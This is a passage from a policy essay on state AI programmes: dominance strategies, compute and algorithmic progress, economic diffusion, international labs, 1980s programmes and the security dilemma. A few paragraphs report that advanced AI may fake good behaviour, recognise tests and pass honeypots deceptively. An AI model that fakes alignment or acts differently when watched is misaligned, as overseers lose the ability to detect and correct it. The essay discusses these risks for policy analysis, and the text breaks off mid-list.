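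The training run in Epoch's estimate is 2,000 times as large as a run of 10²⁶ operations. By Berg and Ho's ratio of chips to computation, the smaller run would take only about 9,000 H100s running for 100 days. Export controls might stop a large country from getting millions of chips, but probably not from getting 9,000.

However, Kaplan says that computing power is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because laboratories use so much of it to run experiments, generate training data and carry out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. A rival with 9,000 chips could train a frontier model if it knew the method, but would struggle to discover the method.

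The gains from better algorithms are also hard to separate from the gains from more computing power. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that some algorithmic improvements help little in small training runs but a lot in large ones. In his hypothetical example, a method makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a large run 4 times as efficient. A laboratory that increased the size of its runs over the same period would record the whole fourfold gain as algorithmic progress. Davidson guesses that companies measure progress often enough to keep this distortion small.

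If methods matter more than the size of one run, as Kaplan's evidence suggests, a dominance programme has to protect its methods, including how it selects data, at least as carefully as it restricts chips. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the published designs and public data collections of 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The tests were tiny by industry standards, but any rival could have had all of those gains because the designs and data were public.

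A rival can also learn from the finished model through distillation, which means training its own model on the answers of a stronger one. Elbaum (2026) warns in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that adversaries don't need to break into the Pentagon's systems, because they can copy much of the ability of the public models those systems depend on. Keeping the models private would close this route but give up the commercial revenue that pays for much of the work.

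Denial can also backfire. Barnett and Scher ask whether export controls push Chinese companies towards Chinese chips, and whether scarcity leads them to use chips more efficiently.

All this makes the lead hard to measure. Kaplan's charts include three models that Anthropic had not released. The strongest, from November, scored 186.3 on Anthropic's index of general capability, while the company's best public model scored 179.4. A foreign government that tested only public models would have underestimated Anthropic.

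Stolen internal figures could mislead too. Laboratories track pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, so lower is better. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its model o3 but scored only 137 on Anthropic's index, against 149 for o3. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. According to 机器之心, the same analysis found no comparable acceleration in an index of general capability, so an intelligence agency that relied on the loss figures could overestimate the gain in ability.

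### Automating AI research

The fourth step is supposed to turn a lead of months into one that nobody can close. Better AI does more of the research, the research produces better AI, and progress speeds up even if the number of chips stays the same. Whether it keeps speeding up depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Davidson describes a common way to estimate this:

r = (growth rate of algorithmic efficiency) / (growth rate of inputs to AI research)

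If r is 1.2, each doubling of the total research done so far doubles the software's efficiency about 1.2 times. In the simplest model, where AI does all the research, each doubling of that total takes 13% less time than the one before, so progress accelerates. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer, and progress slows. Whether the fourth step works therefore depends on a small difference in r.

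In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) uses recent trends to estimate the odds that AI progress becomes self-sustaining. In his model, this requires AI both to take over a larger share of research tasks and to become cheaper to run on the tasks it already does, and neither kind of progress can replace the other. He finds that the first is probably fast enough and that the second is borderline. Progress became self-sustaining in 49% of his simulations.

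Anthropic, a leading AI laboratory, gave unusual access to METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that AI itself accounted for 80% of the recent acceleration in the company's research. Tadepalli replied in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) that the company would have had good reason to give its faster researchers more chips, and that counting those chips brings AI's share below half. Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

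Tadepalli's reply uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45.

If AI multiplies labour by ten but the number of chips stays the same, progress becomes only about 3.5 times as fast. If a merger gave one project four to five times the research chips but no extra labour, progress would be roughly twice as fast. This is the best argument for the first step of the dominance plan after Kaplan's statement. The merged chips would be more useful for thousands of experiments than for one enormous training run.

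People also have to stay in control of what they build. Barnett and Scher expect that advanced systems will be able to fake good behaviour, so the developers may not know they have failed. They recommend preparing well-defined safety projects in advance so that automated researchers can start on them immediately, since human experts will have little time by then. Even with this preparation, they expect that a racing project will solve only the easiest problems.

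### Turning the lead into military capability

A state has to manufacture weapons to turn a lead in AI into a lead in weapons. Suppose Home is six months ahead of Rival in AI and designs a new missile defence, which takes Home 18 months to build. Rival reaches the same design six months later. If Rival's factories also need 18 months, Home has the only working system for six months. If they need only 12 months, both systems are ready at the same time. A state with slower factories could therefore lose its whole lead during manufacturing, unless its AI also speeds up production.

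Military forces that work as intended don't guarantee a political result either. In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (2026), the military analyst John Arquilla argues that American strategic air power failed yet again in the war on Iran, even with the help of AI. Far more advanced AI might do better, but the plan works only if the opponent gives in, and an opponent may decide to endure the damage.

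Barnett and Scher add that the steps a leader would need to take might be technically impossible. A rival might also use sabotage or war to stop the leader from finishing its weapons.

### One named capability, or superintelligence

In Aschenbrenner's version of the plan, the state builds superintelligence first and expects it to produce the decisive weapons. Barnett and Scher suggest it might be much safer to choose one strategic capability in advance and keep the AI no stronger than that capability requires.

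Suppose the programme's goal were to track all of a rival's missile submarines at all times. Engineers could divide the task into sensors, underwater drones and software that picks out submarines from background noise. They could test each part at sea and train AI on sonar recordings without giving it any skill at AI research. The task would have a large surface area, in Levin and Maas's terms, and officials would know when it was finished.

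The rival would also know which capability to counter. It could build quieter submarines or more decoys, or rely more on missiles hidden on land. A single capability would probably give the leader a military advantage but not dominance. Adding more capabilities to close the gaps would bring the programme closer to the general AI it had meant to avoid. If only a superintelligence could find the submarines, the safer version of the plan would be impossible.

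The best argument for aiming at superintelligence is that a rival still building general AI might overtake the narrower programme. This persuades only people who think superintelligence can be both controlled and decisive.

Weaker AI isn't automatically better behaved. Anthropic's automated audits gave the smallest of four recent models a misbehaviour score of 3.19 and the largest a score of 2.67, where lower is better, according to 机器之心. Kaplan calls this result preliminary because the largest model was also the most aware that it might be being tested. A weak model can do less harm when it misbehaves, so there is still a case for pursuing a named capability, but a programme would have to test its narrower systems thoroughly.

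Barnett and Scher mention another way to limit AI capabilities. A state could use AI workers about as capable as people to gain a large economic advantage, and perhaps turn this into stable control later. That would take longer than building a weapon, and other countries would have time to adopt their own AI workers.

A named capability is the better choice for a government that wants military advantage, because it provides most of the benefit with a lower risk of losing control. The choice is harder for a government that insists on dominance, since this safer option probably can't achieve it.

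### How likely the whole plan is to work

A plan that depends on several likely steps can still be unlikely to succeed. Suppose the programme has an 80% chance (an invented figure) of surviving each of MIRI's seven challenges, given that it has survived the earlier ones. Its chance of surviving all seven is then 0.8⁷, or about 21%. It would need about a 91% chance at each challenge to have an even chance of surviving them all.

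The failures also differ greatly in how much harm they do. If the programme meets the challenges in Barnett and Scher's order, 37% of attempts in this example end in proliferation, war or loss of control. An attempt that fails because the technology stalls only wastes a large budget.

The multiplication works because each 80% assumes that the programme has survived the earlier challenges. If an official instead judges each challenge separately and gives the programme an 80% chance every time, the result depends on how the challenges are related:

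- If they are independent, the chance of overall success is again 21%.
- Suppose the world is equally likely to be easy, with a 90% chance at every challenge, or hard, with a 70% chance. Each challenge still averages 80%, but the overall chance rises to 28%, because successes cluster in the easy world.
- If the programme always survives either every challenge or none, the overall chance is 80%.
- If the failures tend to come one at a time, the overall chance can fall to zero. Seven separate 20% chances of failure are more than enough to cover every possible case.

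In a plan for dominance, success at one challenge can make success at another more or less likely. Careful managers would help with security, control of the AI and restraint in using it, so successes in these areas should tend to occur together. Haste helps the state keep its lead but makes war and misaligned systems more likely.

The example is too pessimistic in treating every failure as final. A programme that fell behind for three months might catch up. Dividing almost any plan into enough steps can also make it look hopeless. But anyone who thinks the dominance plan will probably work has to believe either that nearly every step is very likely to succeed or that success at one step makes success at the others more likely, and should be able to say which.

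### What finished would mean

Much of the plan's appeal comes from the Manhattan Project, which did finish. In July 1945 its scientists exploded a bomb in the New Mexico desert, and everyone who saw it knew that it worked. The comparison is now common in government. In February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons, 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*).

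Gibbons argues that nuclear analogies are leading AI policy in the wrong direction, though she finds them useful for showing the danger of giving one person enormous responsibility. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. Unlike a nuclear strike, however, a model's release does its damage later, through many users whom the company doesn't control. Gibbons wants the government to have space and time to deal with those dangers, which is hard to reconcile with a race.

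The analogy with the bomb also fails in other ways that matter for the plan. The bomb was a specific device that did not improve itself and had no goals of its own. Barnett and Scher think that advanced AI probably will have goals, so using it to gain a decisive advantage may be a fundamentally flawed strategy. The analogy is better evidence that a state can move very quickly once a problem can be worked on from many directions at once. But America's monopoly on the bomb lasted only four years, which gives little reason to expect that dominance gained through AI would last.

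An AI programme has no equivalent of the desert test, because reaching superintelligence wouldn't finish the work. A rival might reach it a few months later. Barnett and Scher say that a government which undertakes the project anyway should aim to stabilise the world order, avoid permanent authoritarian rule and give humanity time to think carefully about its future. They also ask how the world could reach a state with no significant annual risk of human extinction. Someone would have to stop every other country from building a dangerous superintelligence, perhaps through AI surveillance, and decide how much interference the goal justified. Without an agreement, that task has no obvious end.

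The leader might be able to use its advantage without violence. Barnett and Scher suggest that it could demonstrate what its AI can do, credibly promise to share the benefits and not to attack, persuade other governments that misaligned AI threatens them too, or build defences strong enough to remove the danger from a rival's AI. They also mention propaganda and manipulation, which might avoid bloodshed but would hardly lead other countries to accept a settlement freely.

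Nobody could enforce the promises. A state that can impose its will on everyone can also break its word, and its rivals know this before they agree. They would have more reason to trust a leading state that was still vulnerable in some way, for instance because it let foreign inspectors into its data centres or left nuclear deterrence intact. A peaceful settlement is therefore easier to imagine for a state that stops short of complete dominance.

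### When to change course

The Manhattan Project also shows why a state programme needs rules for when to stop. Leo Szilard and other scientists supported it because they feared that Nazi Germany would build a bomb first, but the work continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945. In July, 70 scientists signed Szilard's petition for restraint in using the bomb against Japan. The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August.

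A plan for dominance would need to specify in advance what evidence should make the state stop or choose another goal, including evidence about the rival. If good intelligence showed that the rival wasn't racing, or if the rival offered limits that inspectors could check, the main reason for hurrying would be gone. If the rival had drawn level, the plan would have failed at its second step, and going faster would add danger without much prospect of dominance.

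Other evidence would come from the AI itself. Barnett and Scher suggest starting with easier versions of the control problem. If developers can't stop users from prompting a model to break its safety rules, they will probably also fail to give it more complicated safety properties. Testers can also set up honeypots, which are staged opportunities to misbehave, and monitor what the models do in ordinary work. A model may pass only because it recognises the test, so good results are weaker evidence than bad ones.

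A third kind of evidence is economic. If automated researchers used more and more computing power for smaller and smaller gains, r would probably be below 1, and the lead would still be only months. A programme in that position could still buy useful military systems, but it would have no good reason to expect dominance.

Officials would do best to write down these thresholds before the work starts, since by the time a warning appears they will have spent a great deal of money and the rival may be close behind. In that event, Barnett and Scher want the project to become an effort to halt dangerous AI everywhere. With all American frontier development in one place, there would be fewer laboratories to stop, and the project's existing controls on chips and model weights would help to enforce a halt. But the project would have to persuade other countries to stop as well, after years of trying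 to defeat them, and its leaders might have to give up the power it had brought them.

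## What is the plan for success when science or the economy comes first?

A programme for economic growth or scientific discovery can succeed without anyone else losing. It still needs good AI, but most of the gains come later, when firms and laboratories use the AI.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes the best-known case for the economic plan in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He studied three industrial revolutions and concluded that a country rises when a general-purpose technology spreads through its economy faster than through its rivals', and that inventing the technology first matters much less. Ding argues against the "leading sector" view that a country rises by dominating the newest industry. In the late nineteenth century Germany had the top chemists, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding attributes much of this to machine tools,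 which American firms used in one industry after another.

### How a technology spreads

An electric motor did little for a factory that still drove every machine from one central shaft. To get the full benefit, the owner had to give each machine its own motor, which first required better machine tools, as Ding and Dafoe explain in *Engines of power* (2023). The owner also had to rearrange the factory floor and find people who understood the wiring. An insurer that wants AI to settle claims similarly has to connect the model to the claims records, decide which cases still need a person, and retrain the staff.

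Ordinary engineers do most of this work, so Ding's mechanism starts with skills. A country needs schools and training that produce many people who can adapt the technology, as well as a few who can advance it. Mechanics' institutes did this with evening lectures during Britain's industrial revolution, and American universities did it with computer science degrees in the computer age.

Standards make those skills portable. When workshops cut screws to a common pattern, a mechanic doesn't have to learn each workshop's machines afresh, and a repair that works in one town works in the next. Institutions such as British trade associations then put engineers in touch with scientists and entrepreneurs. A government that follows this plan for AI would spend heavily on training, common data formats and advice for small firms. China's AI Plus policy, which promotes the use of AI across the economy,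 has a similar aim.

Ding uses Japan and the United States to show how a country can lead in new industries and still fall behind. In the 1980s Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics and other fast-growing industries, and many Americans expected Japan to overtake them. Japan's income per person peaked in the early 1990s at about 85% of the American level, and its total output at 71%. Ding argues that the gap then widened because computers spread further in the United States, especially in services, and produced a productivity boom there in the 1990s. Ding and Dafoe calculate that even in 2000–05, decades after the first personal computers, the American rate of computerisation was nearly double Japan's.

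*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a journal roundtable on the book, questions this explanation. David Kang argues that Japan had far too few people to match the American economy, and that it stagnated because its governments avoided painful reforms. Ding replies that he compares countries by a mixture of size and efficiency, and that Japan was a serious challenger on that measure. His reply answers the point about population better than the point about reform. A country that avoids reform may also be slow to adopt computers, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the stagnation.

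The main criticism, from Daniel Drezner, is that the theory works best in hindsight. A government has to choose before anyone knows whether a technology will be general-purpose, as electricity turned out to be. The productivity gains may also take decades to arrive, by which time the politicians who funded the training will have left office. Ding answers that researchers can identify likely candidates early, for instance by counting how many kinds of patent mention a technology. He adds that leaders can at least use the theory to see what to avoid. He thinks the United States is well placed to spread AI through its economy, but is too preoccupied with stopping leaks to China. Turning away Chinese students, for example, would shrink its own supply of AI engineers.

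For AI, the long delay is a more serious problem than the hindsight, and the delay might be shorter than in Ding's cases. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask in the same roundtable whether AI is different because it replaces workers and could drive its own spread. An AI agent that could connect itself to an insurer's records would do some of the work that used to need an engineer. If agents can do this work, countries with few engineers could catch up quickly, and a training programme would give less of an advantage than it once did. The insurer would still have to decide whom to blame for a wrong decision.

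### Shared machines and open results

A scientific programme gives many researchers access to equipment that none could afford alone, chooses problems for them to work on and publishes what they find. The usual model is CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. Under Article II of CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), the laboratory has "no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available.

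The Convention also limits what the laboratory may work on. It names the first particle accelerators and their energies, and later programmes needed approval from two thirds of all member states. Each state pays roughly according to its national income but has one vote. The director-general and staff may not take instructions from any government. Member governments gave up less than these rules suggest, because the duty to publish applies to the laboratory, and governments may withhold any information they consider important to their own security.

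*Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (2025) describes similar rules at other institutions. Results from the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, Russia, may serve only peaceful purposes, and "civil clauses" in Germany commit institutions to doing only civilian work.

A CERN for AI would have a data centre instead of an accelerator, and scientists would apply for time on it. The Genesis Mission has some of these features, though within one country. But Article II's ban on military work and its duty to publish would be harder to combine than they are at CERN. A measurement of a particle's mass is of little use to an army, whereas a published model that designs proteins or finds software flaws is useful to any army that downloads it. The ban would stop the laboratory from working for armies but would do little to stop them from benefiting from its research. If the laboratory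 kept a model's weights private to prevent military use, it would need an exception to its duty to publish.

An international laboratory would probably also be slow. Bostrom doubts that international organisations could run a globally competitive AGI project. CERN's first large accelerator, the Proton Synchrotron, began operating in 1959, six years after governments signed the CERN Convention. A laboratory trying to build the world's best model would fail with a delay like that, but one meant only to cure diseases could use the best model it could buy and spend its money on experiments.

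### Apollo instead of Manhattan

The most detailed American plan for a civilian programme comes from two former officials. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, propose to copy the Apollo programme, which put people on the Moon. Matt Chessen was a diplomat, and Craig Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. Their programme would:

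1. spread AI through society, with public education and local offices that help small businesses to adopt it, like the ones that advise American farmers;
2. build useful civilian applications, such as personal tutoring and better health care;
3. fund technical approaches to AI that companies neglect;
4. pay for research on safety and security;
5. collect national data, including records of how experts solve difficult problems;
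6. expand the supply of energy, especially from nuclear power;
7. use diplomacy to avoid a dangerous race with China.

By one estimate, the military Manhattan Project and the civilian Apollo programme each cost about 0.4% of American national income a year, which would be $100 billion today. On these figures, a civilian programme need not be smaller than a military one.

Much of Chessen and Martell's argument is about trust. They think a secret military AI programme could damage trust in AI, and that people don't adopt technology they distrust. They compare this to nuclear power, which by their count has caused 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years, but which the public came to fear, partly because people connected it with nuclear weapons. Their argument is plausible, although nuclear power stations are also expensive to build, which would have slowed the industry even if everyone had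 liked them.

Apollo is an odd model for an economic plan. It was part of a race with the Soviet Union, and everyone could see when it had reached its goal. Chessen and Martell criticise the Manhattan Project for serving a single use, but Apollo also had a single purpose, landing people on the Moon. They admire Apollo for its side effects, such as scholarships, new technology and the beginnings of a commercial launch industry. They also recommend their programme as a way to achieve the Trump administration's goal of "global AI dominance". Their plan leaves it unclear which aim should take priority if sharing a model with small businesses would also help China to catch up.

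### What to count, and who gets the chips

Adoption, the obvious measure of an economic programme, is easy to exaggerate because a firm may buy a thousand AI licences and use ten. In the roundtable by Drezner and colleagues, the historian Victor Seow asks what counts as successful uptake and by whose measure. A ministry would learn more by measuring how much of a firm's work depends on AI, and more still by measuring output per hour.

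Output per hour responds slowly to new technology, however. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that you could see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics. The American productivity boom came in the following decade, so a government judging computers by the 1987 statistics would have given up on them too early. But officials could also use this delay to excuse a failing programme. The programme therefore needs intermediate targets, such as how many hospitals can run a new scheduling system without outside help, and a date by which productivity should start to rise.

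Discoveries are also hard to count, because AI makes it easy to produce papers. It is better to measure whether independent researchers confirm a finding and whether it proves useful in practice, for example when a new material ends up in batteries or a new drug passes its clinical trials.

None of these measures has an endpoint. *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, by Martin and Halina, suggests that AI has more in common with the electricity grid. The grid grew piece by piece, began in the private sector and needed regulation before it could work on a large scale. A government could finish one part of it, such as connecting every farm, and then move on to another. An AI programme could likewise set a deadline for each hospital system or research problem, but none for AI as a whole.

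The programme would also use its computing power differently. Going by Kaplan's figures, about 9,000 common AI chips may be enough for a frontier training run, so a state with 100,000 could do one and still have about nine tenths of its chips for schools, firms and laboratories. But it would struggle to discover the training method without using many more chips for experiments, so a programme that puts users first may have to license its models from a company and accept being somewhat behind the frontier.

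### When faster adoption beats a better model

How much being behind matters depends on how fast AI improves and spreads. Suppose, with invented numbers, that country A is a year ahead of country B at the frontier. The value of AI to an organisation that uses it grows by 50% a year in both countries, so B's AI is always worth two thirds as much as A's. Organisations that use AI make up 10% of each economy at the start, and that share rises by 5 percentage points a year in A and 10 in B. The economies are the same size, and useful output is the value of the AI multiplied by the share of the economy that uses it.

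| Year | A: value of AI | A: share using it | A: useful output | B: value of AI | B: share using it | B: useful output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10% | 10 | 67 | 10% | 7 |
| 1 | 150 | 15% | 23 | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| 2 | 225 | 20% | 45 | 150 | 30% | 45 |
| 3 | 338 | 25% | 84 | 225 | 40% | 90 |
| 4 | 506 | 30% | 152 | 338 | 50% | 169 |

B catches up in year 2 and leads after that, though its model is still a year behind. By year 4, B has also produced more in total since the start.

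B's whole economy uses AI by year 9. After that, B can gain only from better models, while A is still spreading AI through its economy. A retakes the lead during the twelfth year, when more than two thirds of its economy uses AI. To stay ahead, B would have to spend some of its extra income before then on closing the gap in frontier models.

The general rule is that B produces more whenever

(B's share ÷ A's share) > gᴸ,

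where g is the factor by which AI's value grows each year and L is A's lead in years. In the example, B needs 1.5 times A's share. If AI's value doubled every year, B would need twice A's share, and it would never get there, because the ratio peaks at about 1.8 in year 9. Ding's cases come from technologies that improved over decades, so a year's lead was worth little. If automated AI research makes progress much faster, the frontier matters more, even to a government that cares only about growth.

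Growth here means growth in usefulness, which may be much slower than growth in test scores. For example, a new model may prove harder theorems than its predecessor but be no better at settling insurance claims.

The result would reverse if a short lead could be decisive. Suppose that AI worth 150 in the table can also design a weapon that would disarm an opponent. A has such AI in year 1 and B in year 2. If each country needs six months to build and deploy the weapon, only A has it from the middle of year 1 to the middle of year 2. B's useful output overtakes A's halfway through that period, but this doesn't help B if A has already imposed its terms.

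A could also lose its window through slow deployment, just as it could through slow factories in the missile-defence example. So a government that expects a decisive window must also care about adoption, at least in its armed forces and arms factories. A government that expects nuclear deterrence to hold has little reason to plan around such a window.

### Two programmes of the 1980s

In the 1980s, Japan ran a civilian programme to build intelligent computers and the United States ran a military one. Japan's was the trade ministry's Fifth Generation project, run by a central institute called ICOT with staff from the country's computer manufacturers. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the project's cost from 1982 to 1992 at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and its staff at around 100 young engineers.

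The project made one large technical bet. According to ICOT's *Aim of the Project*, the engineers wanted to combine parallel processing, in which many processors work at once, with logic programming, in which a programmer supplies facts and rules and the computer works out what follows. According to ICOT's *R&D History of the FGCS Project*, they divided the work into three stages and planned each in detail only at the end of the one before, and the budget depended on the results so far.

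The IPSJ Computer Museum lists five models of the machines ICOT built, including one with 512 processors, and says that two of them are now in the National Science Museum in Tokyo. Bibel (1992), an outside evaluator, praised the use of logic to design both machines and software, and the "enormous gains" from parallel processing, in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*. But many critics called the project a failure because it had little commercial success. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, reply that industrial competitiveness was never its goal, and that the government was paying for basic research to benefit the whole world.

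The American programme, DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative, began in 1983, partly out of concern about Japan. The original plan, DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), includes three military projects: a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for pilots, and a system to help run a battle from an aircraft carrier group. The demands of these projects were supposed to "pull" the underlying technology forward. DARPA also promised gains for the wider economy and meant to pass the results to industry. It expected to spend about $600 million in the first five years. Over the decade it spent an extra $1 billion, according to Roland and Shiman's history, *Strategic Computing* (2002).

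DARPA was supposed to coordinate chips, computers and software from a single office, but its managers changed course repeatedly. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme. The programme never achieved machine intelligence, and by the early 1990s the agency had moved its most successful work into a separate effort on powerful computers.

Even so, some of the products were useful. The US Navy adopted two of the planning systems. In 1990 the army used a tool called DART to plan the move of a corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf. Military planners had mostly done such work by hand, taking days or weeks, and DART was meant to do it in hours. By late 1989 one speech system could recognise a thousand-word vocabulary with 94% accuracy, whoever was speaking.

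John Alic reviewed the programme's history in *Computer technology* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2003) and saw few civilian benefits by then. Federal agencies and defence contractors had bought 90% of the parallel computers that Thinking Machines, the programme's best-known company, made before it went bankrupt. Alic still thought it would be misleading to call the programme a failure, because its goals were varied and such technologies take a long time to mature.

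On this record the American military programme looks better, likely in part because officers with a real problem tried the prototypes and asked for changes. A civilian programme could do the same by working with hospitals or railways from the start. But the American programme also had more than twice as much money and access to the world's strongest computer science departments. Both programmes missed their most ambitious goal, probably because the science of the 1980s was too immature for any choice of goal or management to compensate.

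The two aims also overlapped. DARPA's officials promised economic strength, and Japan's trade ministry may have wanted basic science more than sales. More importantly, the Fifth Generation project did not test Ding's plan, because a hundred engineers in one institute built special machines and nobody set out to put computers into ordinary Japanese offices. By Ding's reasoning, even brilliant machines would have done little for Japan's productivity. A fairer test would compare a military programme with one that trained thousands of programmers and helped ordinary firms use what they could already buy.

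### Would a civilian programme leave the country exposed?

Ding argues that a civilian AI programme can also strengthen a country's armed forces, because wealth and skill convert into military power. This is his reply to the objection that a country may fill its hospitals with AI while its rival puts AI into missiles. He and Allan Dafoe tested the argument by studying how armed forces adopted electricity. In 1904 the Russian military pioneered electronic countermeasures in battle, but Russia had few electrical firms and engineers and could not exploit electricity as fully as Britain did. Russia kept pace with Britain in submarines, which suggests that its weakness was in electricity rather than in its navy generally. Ding and Dafoe also cite Michael Beckley's study of hundreds of battles and wars from 1898 to 1987, in which countries with more productive economies tended to fight more effectively.

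Drezner and Michael Horowitz think a general-purpose technology gives the leading country less of an advantage, because they expect it to spread quickly between armed forces and narrow the gaps. Ding and Dafoe answer that buying one dynamo is easy, but electrifying communications, fortifications and weapons is much harder. Their evidence is mainly one technology and a comparison with one other, so it supports their reply but doesn't prove it. If Drezner and Horowitz are right, a country that had put civilian AI first could also catch up quickly in military AI.

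But the conversion takes time. Militaries took many decades to adopt electricity fully. Factories can switch faster in an emergency. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in Michigan in 1941, and by 1944 the plant was producing a bomber every hour. Two oceans protected the United States during those three years, but a country that shares a border with its enemy might have only weeks to convert.

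Conversion would be too slow if war were likely before the factories could switch, or if a rival were about to gain a decisive weapon that it could use within months. It would also be too slow for equipment with no civilian equivalent. A country can fairly quickly teach its software engineers to plan military logistics, but it can't turn a cargo ship into a missile submarine. A government that needed missile submarines would have to buy them in advance, whatever the purpose of its AI programme.

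Putting the military first doesn't remove the delay in getting new technology to the armed forces. Alic estimated in 2003 that new American military systems took 15 to 20 years to reach the field. A secret laboratory could have a brilliant design that the armed forces weren't yet using, while a country with a civilian programme might already have companies whose products its soldiers could buy and adapt. The civilian programme would be most dangerous for a country whose armed forces had never tested those products or trained anyone to use them.

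## How would rivals respond to each goal?

How exposed a civilian programme leaves a country depends partly on how its rivals respond. They have to guess what the programme is for, and they can mistake a civilian programme for a military one or the reverse. A foreign government that believes the programme is medical research can wait for the published results and use them. If it believes the programme is a bid for dominance, it may race, steal the work or attack the data centres.

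### The security dilemma

When a state makes itself safer, it often makes others less safe, even if it wants only to be left alone. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the classic account of this problem. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same ships could raid Germany's trade and cut off its colonies, whatever the British intended. Private citizens can usually protect themselves without threatening their neighbours, for example by putting bars on their windows.

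Two variables determine how severe the dilemma is. The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage, meaning whether it is easier to destroy an enemy's army and take its land than to hold one's own. When defence has the advantage, a state can answer a rival's build-up with a smaller one, and the arms race dies down. When attack has it, both sides have reason to arm quickly and, in a crisis, to strike first. The second variable is whether outsiders can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. For example, a state that has little besides forts poses little threat to its neighbours, because forts can't be used to invade.

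| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Others can't tell the two kinds of preparation apart | Most dangerous: peaceful states arm like aggressors, and a crisis rewards whoever strikes first | Rivals still alarm each other, but each can be safe with modest forces |
| Others can tell them apart | Peaceful states can show that they are peaceful, and aggressors give warning, but attacks can still succeed | Safest: peaceful states have no reason to prepare an attack |

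Leaders act on what they believe about these variables. In 1914 European governments expected attack to bring a quick victory, so each was afraid to wait. But trenches and machine guns gave defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis thinks that if governments had known this, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of into enemy territory. By the same reasoning, a widespread belief in a decisive AI weapon could make a crisis more dangerous even if nobody can build such a weapon.

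A state's response also depends on how much it would lose if it held back and its rival didn't. When American officials argued over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the country could survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought one would make catastrophe almost certain. In AI, the size of the loss depends on the programme's goal. A country that falls a year behind in an economic contest loses income but can respond once it sees what its rival has done, whereas a country that expects to be disarmed can't safely wait for clear evidence.

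### What a rival can see of an AI programme

Nobody knows yet whether AI will favour attack or defence. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper published by OpenAI, reports interviews with senior national security leaders, none of whom was confident of predicting the outcome. The answer may differ between fields. A model that finds software flaws helps defenders if engineers can install fixes before attackers use the flaws; otherwise, it helps attackers.

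AI could upset arrangements that used to be fairly safe, such as the one around missile submarines. In 1978 Jervis treated submarine-launched missiles as an almost purely defensive weapon, because they can retaliate against cities but are not the main means of finding or sinking other submarines. Each side could therefore build as many as it liked without threatening the other's. A state that wanted to reassure its rival could give up research on hunting submarines. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster, which would give navies a century's worth of progress by 2040. A government with such a general research system would find it much harder to reassure anyone by closing one laboratory, because the same system could take up submarine research a week later.

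The same goes for AI programmes as a whole, since a satellite picture of a data centre won't reveal its purpose. Jervis found that states become more alarmed by a railway near their border if it has no commercial value, and a similar test helps somewhat here. A rival can see why a country needs a data centre that serves millions of customers. It would worry more about one of the same size with no visible customers, though the country could set aside half the chips at even a busy commercial site for something else.

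In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman (2025) are more hopeful about agreements on superintelligence than on AI in general. They borrow a finding from the arms control scholars Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe that agreements work best when a technology's military and civilian uses look different and the technology isn't already part of everyday life. Inspectors can then check it without learning other secrets. Ordinary AI meets neither condition. A project to build superintelligence might meet both, because it would need the very largest data centres and no firm would yet depend on its product.

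They add in a footnote that much better algorithms would weaken this argument, and Kaplan's figures suggest that this has begun to happen. A frontier training run may now be too small to stand out, and a company could hide the experiments leading up to it among its normal business.

AI therefore belongs in the upper row of the table for now, but nobody knows which column it belongs in. A science programme can try to move down a row by publishing its results, employing foreign researchers and letting inspectors see how it uses its computing power. These steps do little harm to a science programme, whose work is meant for others to use, but a dominance programme would lose much of its lead by taking them. A rival could therefore treat them as evidence that the programme is not seeking dominance.

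### How hostility changes the safety that teams choose

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of a race to the first powerful AI. It has five parts:

1. Each team has a capability *c*, which is a random number between 0 and µ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a team can make up for a lack of skill by taking less care.
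4. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
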